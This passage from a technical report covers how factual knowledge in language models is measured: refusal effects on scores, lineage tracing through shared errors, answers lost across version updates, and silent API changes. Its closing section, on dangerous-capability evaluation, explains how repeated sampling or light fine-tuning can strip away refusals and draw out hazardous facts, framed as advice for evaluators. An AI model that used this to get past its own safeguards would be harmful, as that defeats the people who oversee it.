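Li's score gives no credit for declining to answer, so a model that becomes more cautious loses points even if its weights still hold the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Refusals probably explain most of the gap, but the older model's answers don't prove that the newer one knows the same facts.

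Scores do not rise steadily from one release to the next. GPT-5 scored 75.8%, the next four versions scored between 68.0% and 72.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Claude Opus's score rose from 51.1% for version 4 to 73.5% for version 4.6, then fell to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals.

Thinking can also raise a model's score substantially. The average gain across 30 models was only 2.3 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 60.1% to 77.3%. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but using the formula in reverse to estimate its size from its score gives 181 billion without thinking and 2.2 trillion with it.

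Li uses the formula to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, roughly a factor of three in each direction. A factor of three corresponds to about 8 points on the benchmark, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is larger. The band is probably too narrow for cautious models, because Li fitted the formula without models that refuse excessively.

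The estimates also depend heavily on the scoring. The first version of the study took points off for wrong answers but raised any negative tier score to zero, which favoured small models that guess a lot. It put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence stopped raising negative scores to zero, removed 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, and got about 1.5 trillion. In reply, Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers. Deducting two points for each wrong answer would raise the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declines to answer, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, and lower the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost always guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

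### Tracing a model's origin through its mistakes

A new version may be the old model with further training, or the result of a new training run that had to learn every fact again. Developers often don't say which. Li looks for clues in the mistakes that two models share on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6:

$$\text{HSS} = \frac{\text{number of questions where both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{number of questions where both give a wrong answer}}$$

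HSS stands for hallucination similarity score. Refusals don't count as wrong answers here. If two unrelated models don't know when a museum opened, they have many wrong years to choose from and will rarely pick the same one. Among pairs of models from different companies with at least ten shared errors, the median score was zero. Li interprets the scores as follows:

- 0.30 or more, with a large overlap in correct answers as well: the same weights, possibly with different settings or light further training;
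- from 0.10 to 0.30: further training of a common ancestor;
- below 0.10, with at least ten shared errors: a new training run.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored 0.56, which suggests that they have the same weights. The next table shows other pairs. The number of identical errors is the published score multiplied by the number of shared errors.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | HSS | Li's interpretation |
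|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | Further training |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 33 | 3 | 0.09 | New training run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0 | 0.00 | New training run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15 | 2 | 0.13 | Borderline further training |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 7 | 0.10 | Further training |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 48 | 1 | 0.02 | New training run |

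The results for GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also suggest that each version came from a new training run. DeepSeek seems to have trained V3 further to produce V3.1 (0.23). The Chinese company Z.ai seems to have used a new run for GLM-4.6 (0.04), further training for GLM-4.7 (0.21) and another new run for GLM-5 (0.01).

The counts are too small to settle most of these cases. With one more identical error, Claude Opus 4.6 would count as further training of Opus 4.5, and with one fewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would count as a new run. If two models have a common ancestor and give the same wrong answer for 15% of their shared errors in the long run, a test that finds only 15 shared errors still has about a 32% chance of wrongly indicating a new training run. Cautious models reduce the counts further, because every refusal removes a possible shared error.

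Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the few cases with outside confirmation, since Anthropic described it as an update to the post-training of Opus 4. Its score of 0.89 correctly indicates a close relationship, but it falls in the range for identical weights. The test therefore seems better at detecting a relationship than at identifying its kind. A low score could mean either that a model was trained from scratch or that an older model was changed a great deal.

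Some pairs from different companies also score highly. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 21 questions they both got wrong. One company may have trained on text from the other's model, or both may have used the same misleading sources. Li checked about 14,000 such pairs and does not treat this one as proof. Two models would also appear to share an error if both gave the right answer and the reference answer was wrong. Benjamin and Lawrence found some wrong reference answers but did not examine this test in detail.

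### Answers lost in an update

When a new version replaces an old one, users notice the questions it no longer answers correctly. Each of these is a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

$$\text{NFR} = P(c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1)$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are 1 if the old or new version answers a question correctly and 0 if not. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The old version gets 600 right, the new one gets 700 right, and the negative flip rate is 10%:

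| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Old version wrong | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The new version lost 60 answers and gained 160, but its overall score shows only the net gain of 100. The two versions' total scores alone are compatible with any loss rate from 0 to 50%.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured flips in an earlier generation of small open models by fine-tuning the old and new versions of each model on the same task and comparing the results. It reports flips as a share of all questions, which would give 6% instead of 10% in the example above. The last column of this table converts that rate to a share of the old version's correct answers.

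| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Lost, of all questions | Lost, of old correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 34.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 19.6% |

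Llama's score on HellaSwag hardly changed, yet about a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong in one direction or the other.

To reduce such flips, Echterhoff and colleagues trained the new version a little further. Where it predicted the next token correctly, they kept it close to its own earlier probabilities, and where it was wrong, they moved it towards the old version's probabilities. This cut Llama's flips on HellaSwag by about 40% and raised its accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. Part of the reduction may come from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes overall is likely to make fewer on questions the old version got right. The method is also less useful when the old version is poor. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it lowered the new version's accuracy on GSM8K from 30.0% to 27.0%, because Phi 1 had solved only 3.4% of the problems.

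### Why lost answers are hard to predict

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to open models. Five were between versions of roughly similar ability, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger step that they treated separately. These are the negative flip rates for the other five:

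| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

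Updated models missed many questions that their predecessors had answered correctly, even when the overall score rose sharply. Gemma gained 14.2 points on MMLU-Pro but lost about a quarter of its earlier correct answers. Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly, but it correctly answered about 260 that Llama 3 had missed, so its score fell by only 0.6 points.

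Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signs that the new version had lost an answer. One was low confidence in the new version's answer. Another was likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable that answer is under the new version than under the old one. They rated each signal by AUROC, which here is the chance that the signal ranks a lost answer as riskier than one the model kept.

On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and most other signals added little. A measure of how far the two versions' probabilities for the options differed scored close to 1, but only because it detects that the answer has changed, and any change from a right answer is a flip. Likelihood drift improved predictions for three of the five updates on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, and helped most often on code. Combining signals rarely worked better than using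 the best one.

This may be because the tasks require different kinds of answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk. A program can be fluent and probable throughout and still fail because of one line. Sheng and Lu offer this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the best signal also varied between updates on the same task.

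On MMLU-Pro, the old version's low confidence in an answer predicted fairly well which answers would be lost, with scores from 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, close to chance.

In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which old answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the new version's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Low confidence suggests that the new answer is wrong, but it doesn't indicate whether the old one was right.

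Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version recovered 5 of 17 lost answers with Gemma on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other trials, rerouting based on likelihood drift or a similar signal recovered some lost answers but didn't improve accuracy, because the old version also got questions wrong that the new one had got right.

### Lost facts and lost skills

A negative flip doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost a fact. One of Sheng and Lu's examples is a problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen3 made a reasoning mistake and answered $2,925, which is the result if the weekday classes are counted once instead of five times. In a coding example, the new version used the wrong formula for the number of collisions between two lines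 of cars.

A third example looks more like a lost fact, though a single question can't confirm that. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Howler monkeys are famously loud land animals, so Qwen3 may still encode the fact about whales.

Lucky guesses also inflate flip rates on multiple-choice tests. GPQA questions have four options, and Gemma 1.1 answered only 28% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky, so the 47.2% flip rate is weak evidence of how much knowledge the update removed.

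Neither study includes a test of only factual questions. MMLU-Pro and GPQA mix knowledge with reasoning, and HellaSwag mostly tests common sense. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments isolate facts, but they cover a single round of fine-tuning and don't compare successive releases.

In Li's results, GPT-5 answered about 77% of the factual questions correctly and GPT-5.1 about 70%, so GPT-5.1 must have missed at least 9% of the questions GPT-5 got right. The actual rate is higher if GPT-5.1 also correctly answered some questions that GPT-5 missed. The 9% figure counts refusals as misses, so it doesn't show how many facts GPT-5.1 no longer had. Li has published the models' individual responses, so other researchers could count the lost answers directly and separate wrong answers from refusals.

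## Testing what a deployed model knows

Anyone who depends on a deployed model can count the answers lost in an update by testing it with questions about the subjects that matter to them. But the result applies only to the weights, prompts and serving setup they tested. The serving setup is the hardware, software, filters and settings a company uses to run the model. Most users see only a product name, and the company may change the model or its serving setup under that name.

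### What a model name refers to

Programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface) and specify the model by name. Some names are pinned, so they always refer to the same version, called a snapshot. Others are aliases, which the model's developer can point to a newer version at any time.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind each model ID will not change. IDs have had no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but an undated ID such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" is still a pinned version. The older name "claude-sonnet-4-5", by contrast, is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that changes to these occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

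OpenAI offers both kinds of name. It describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, and lists only one for GPT-6 Astra. The alias "chat-latest" points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released the alias on May 5, 2026 and updated it to new snapshots on May 28, June 24 and August 6. A test from early May would have been out of date by May 28. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol rather than "chat-latest" for commercial products.

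The model behind a name can change even when the name includes a version number. Facchini (2026) reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* that Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8. The old name still works, so a program that uses it now gets answers from a different model without any error message.

Facchini also compared how much notice companies promise before they retire a generally available model:

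| Company | Stated notice | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral AI | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large, November 2024 version) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same, so even a user who pins a version will eventually have to test a replacement, perhaps within a few months.

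In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model developers. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model behind the API was the one described in its safety report. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot can answer should therefore test the chatbot itself, since the API may run another version with a different system prompt.

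### Changes under a fixed name

A model can begin to answer differently even when it is pinned to a dated version. Facchini had GPT-4.1 decide how much to invest in an invented startup 5,400 times in September 2025 and another 5,400 times a year later, using the same prompts and dated model ID. Taken together, the model's preferences for founders with particular names and universities changed more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single preference showed a clear change under the strictest test. Facchini detected no change between September and October 2026.

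This experiment measured bias rather than factual recall, and it cannot show whether OpenAI changed the weights or only how it served them. OpenAI reported a serving-only change in February 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged.

Identical requests can also produce different results when the model hasn't changed. A company processes many users' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the probabilities the model computes for a given request. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. A tester therefore has to distinguish a lasting change from this background variation.

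Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do so with a prompt that consists of the single letter "x". They request one token of output many times and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Let $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in two periods, and $n$ the number of tokens observed. The difference between the periods is:

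$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The method shuffles the measurements between the two periods and recalculates $S$ many times to find out how large $S$ gets by chance. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method only works where the API returns log probabilities, as it did for 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway. It also cannot show whether a change affected the model's factual knowledge,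 so a suspected change is a reason to rerun a factual test.

### Whether a host serves the published model

Many companies run open models such as Llama for paying customers. A host may use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, to save money. Allen-Zhu and Li found that strong quantization can reduce the number of facts a model holds.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check a host from the text it returns:

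1. Run the published weights on a set of prompts, such as the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, and collect about ten continuations of each.
2. Send the same prompts to the host, with the same sampling settings.
3. Count how many positions match when two continuations of the same prompt are laid side by side.
4. Compare the matches within each collection with the matches between the two collections.

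If $k(y,y')$ is the number of matching positions, $P$ is the published model and $Q$ is the host's, the distance between them for one prompt is:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose two continuations from the published model match in 12 positions on average, two from the host's model match in 14, and one from each match in 9. The distance is $12 + 14 - 18 = 8$. If the host served the published model, all three averages would be equal in the long run and the distance would be zero.

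In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The test allowed for two common levels of numerical precision, so it did not flag a host just for using the lower one. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was.

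A different distribution of text doesn't necessarily mean fewer correct answers. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. The audit is also more than two years old, and hosts have changed their systems since. But outsiders still know little about those systems. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it served each model. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, which lets a tester confirm later that the same deployment is running.

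The risk is much greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three services that claimed to resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model by characteristic patterns in its answers. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers also found 187 academic papers that used such services, so some published results may come from a different model than the one named.

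### What factual benchmarks score

Public benchmarks help a buyer choose which models to test, but their scoring methods treat "I don't know" differently. SimpleQA Verified sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. It also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right.

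Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of score matters. On 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| F1, as in SimpleQA Verified | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Index, as in AA-Omniscience | 20 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 100% | 20% |

Model A gives more correct answers, through either more knowledge or better guessing, but model B is safer for someone who cannot check the answers. The index's penalty of one point per error corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' 50% confidence threshold, and a hospital might want a much higher threshold.

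A model's rank on either benchmark can also change with its thinking setting or its access to search. Neither benchmark is likely to contain many questions about a particular company's products or a particular country's tax rules, so users need their own questions to test a model on those topics.

### A test for a version change

A user who is about to switch versions can compare the two as follows:

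1. Write a fixed set of questions from real use, with reference answers and the date on which each answer was checked. Include facts that have changed recently and some questions that the model should decline. Keep the set private so that it doesn't end up in training data.
2. Divide the questions into groups, such as products, regulations and people, and write several wordings of each.
3. Record the exact model ID, the host, the date, the system prompt and the settings for thinking and sampling. Turn search off to test the weights, then run the test again with the setup that users will have.
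4. Ask each wording several times. Run the old version twice, on different days, to see how much its answers vary without an update.
5. Grade every answer as correct, wrong or abstained, using the same grader for both versions.
6. Compare the versions question by question, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Ma and colleagues' comparisons of GPT-3.5 versions support the second step. In these comparisons, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, so such failures are too common for a single one to justify rejecting an update. But on one dataset, 90% of the new errors involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. An average over all the discussions would have hidden most of that pattern.

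The prompt's wording mattered just as much. One silent update lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but raised it from 73.3% to 77.4% when the instruction included two examples. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have been wrong about how the update affected accuracy with the other.

A model's answers are probably most likely to change on questions near the edge of its knowledge, so it makes sense to include many of them. Wang and Lu automate the search for such questions with a program that writes one question after another and earns a reward whenever the model's uncertainty changes sharply. They tested it on small, older models. Most users would find it easier to reuse past questions that the old version sometimes got wrong.

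Here is an invented result for 300 questions, after taking the majority verdict over all wordings and samples:

| | New version correct | New version wrong | New version abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 180 | 12 | 18 | 210 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 |
| Old version abstained | 10 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 210 | 42 | 48 | 300 |

Both versions score 70%, but the new one failed to answer correctly 30 questions that the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 14.3%. A user would notice the 18 it declined to answer but might not notice the 12 it answered wrongly. Overall, wrong answers fell from 60 to 42.

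A test of whether that fall could be luck uses only the questions whose results changed. The new version fixed 35 errors and introduced 17. If the update had made no difference, each of these 52 questions would have been equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 17 new errors still need individual attention if any of them could cause harm.

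*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed test set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change, and going back to the earlier setup if reliability drops substantially. Going back is only possible while the old version is still available, so the test should be run well before that version is retired.

### What no failures can show

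Suppose the new version answers all 300 questions in a critical group correctly. Its true failure rate $p$ on such questions may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a model fails none of 300 questions, the test supports a claim that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. With three failures, the bound would be about 2.6%.

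The calculation assumes that the 300 questions are independent and resemble the questions users will ask. Questions that cover 30 facts in ten wordings each are not independent, because a model that lacks a fact will tend to fail on all ten. If the model always got all ten wordings of a fact right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only 30 independent questions, and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

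### Matching the remedy to the fault

When a model fails questions on a test, a tester can look for the cause by asking them again with thinking turned on, in other wordings, or as multiple choice. If the right answer appears repeatedly in free responses, the model probably encodes the fact but has trouble recalling it. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence, because the model may have guessed or eliminated the other options. WikiProfile's encoding questions, which supply the text around a fact, are another way to check whether the model encodes it.

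| Likely fault | Typical sign | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | Fails in every form, with varying wrong answers | Supply a document or allow search |
| The fact is out of date | Gives an answer that used to be right | Supply a current, dated document |
| The fact is hard to reach | Succeeds with some wordings or with thinking | Change the prompt or allow thinking |
| The model guesses | Gives different answers when asked again | Abstain when repeated answers disagree |
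| The serving setup has changed | Answers shift under the same model ID | Compare hosts, or ask the provider |

Testers who want to know why a model got a fact wrong should first try different prompts and let the model think, and only then give it a document. A document that contains the answer can help whether the model lacks the fact or has trouble recalling it, so a correct answer at that stage doesn't show which problem the model had.

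### Documents that contradict the model's memory

When a supplied document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow either. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of editing methods, a model that received new facts as text usually repeated them but did much worse on questions that depended on them. Some of those failures may come from poor reasoning or retrieval, but the gap suggests that a model may repeat a new fact without applying it consistently.

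A high rate of following documents isn't always desirable, because a model that always prefers documents will replace a correct memory with a false statement when a search returns a page with an error. To measure whether a model follows documents too rarely or too often, a tester can ask the same question three times: without a document, with a correct document that contradicts the model's own answer, and with a document containing an error the tester has inserted. A good system would accept the correct document and question the altered one. But it can do so only if something distinguishes them, such as a date, a named source or agreement with other documents.

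The test should include facts the model knows very well and facts it barely knows, because how well it knows a fact may affect the result. Questions about recent changes also need clear dates. If a document is undated, a model with old knowledge cannot tell whether an unfamiliar chief executive named in it is a recent appointment or a mistake.

### When evaluators hope for failure

Safety evaluators sometimes ask questions that they hope a model cannot answer, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. A wrong answer or a refusal is weak evidence that the weights lack the information. The model may need the question worded differently, may produce the answer only rarely, or may have learned to decline. A separate filter may also have blocked the model's answer.

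If a model gives a dangerous fact in 0.1% of attempts, a test of 300 attempts will miss it 74% of the time, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Without expertise, that person could struggle to recognise the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. But Davidson and colleagues showed that a model can often judge an answer that it rarely produces, so the model might help with the selection. Evaluators should therefore also test whether a model can recognise the right answer when shown it.

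The upper bound of 1% also applies only to requests like those in the test. A determined person will keep the prompts that work and improve them rather than choose prompts at random. Yin and colleagues' prompt search did much the same with ordinary factual questions.

If others can train the model further, its refusals offer even less assurance. As earlier sections described, a little fine-tuning on harmless facts can stop a model from refusing to answer, and reinforcement learning can bring out answers it almost never gave before. This matters most for models with published weights, which anyone with enough computing power can train, and for services that let customers fine-tune a model.

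Evaluators can prepare for this by training a copy themselves. The training questions should have the same form as the dangerous ones but cover harmless facts that the model already partly knows. Training on unknown facts damages recall and could hide the knowledge that the evaluators are looking for. If the trained copy then reliably outputs a dangerous fact that the training data neither contains nor implies, the original weights almost certainly held it.

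If the copy still fails, the model more likely lacks the knowledge, especially if the developer also filtered the subject out of the pretraining data. The evidence is much weaker after unlearning, which may only have suppressed the answer. In either case, the result applies only to the current weights. Someone with documents on the subject can put them in the prompt or train the model on them, and no test of the model's present knowledge can rule that out.
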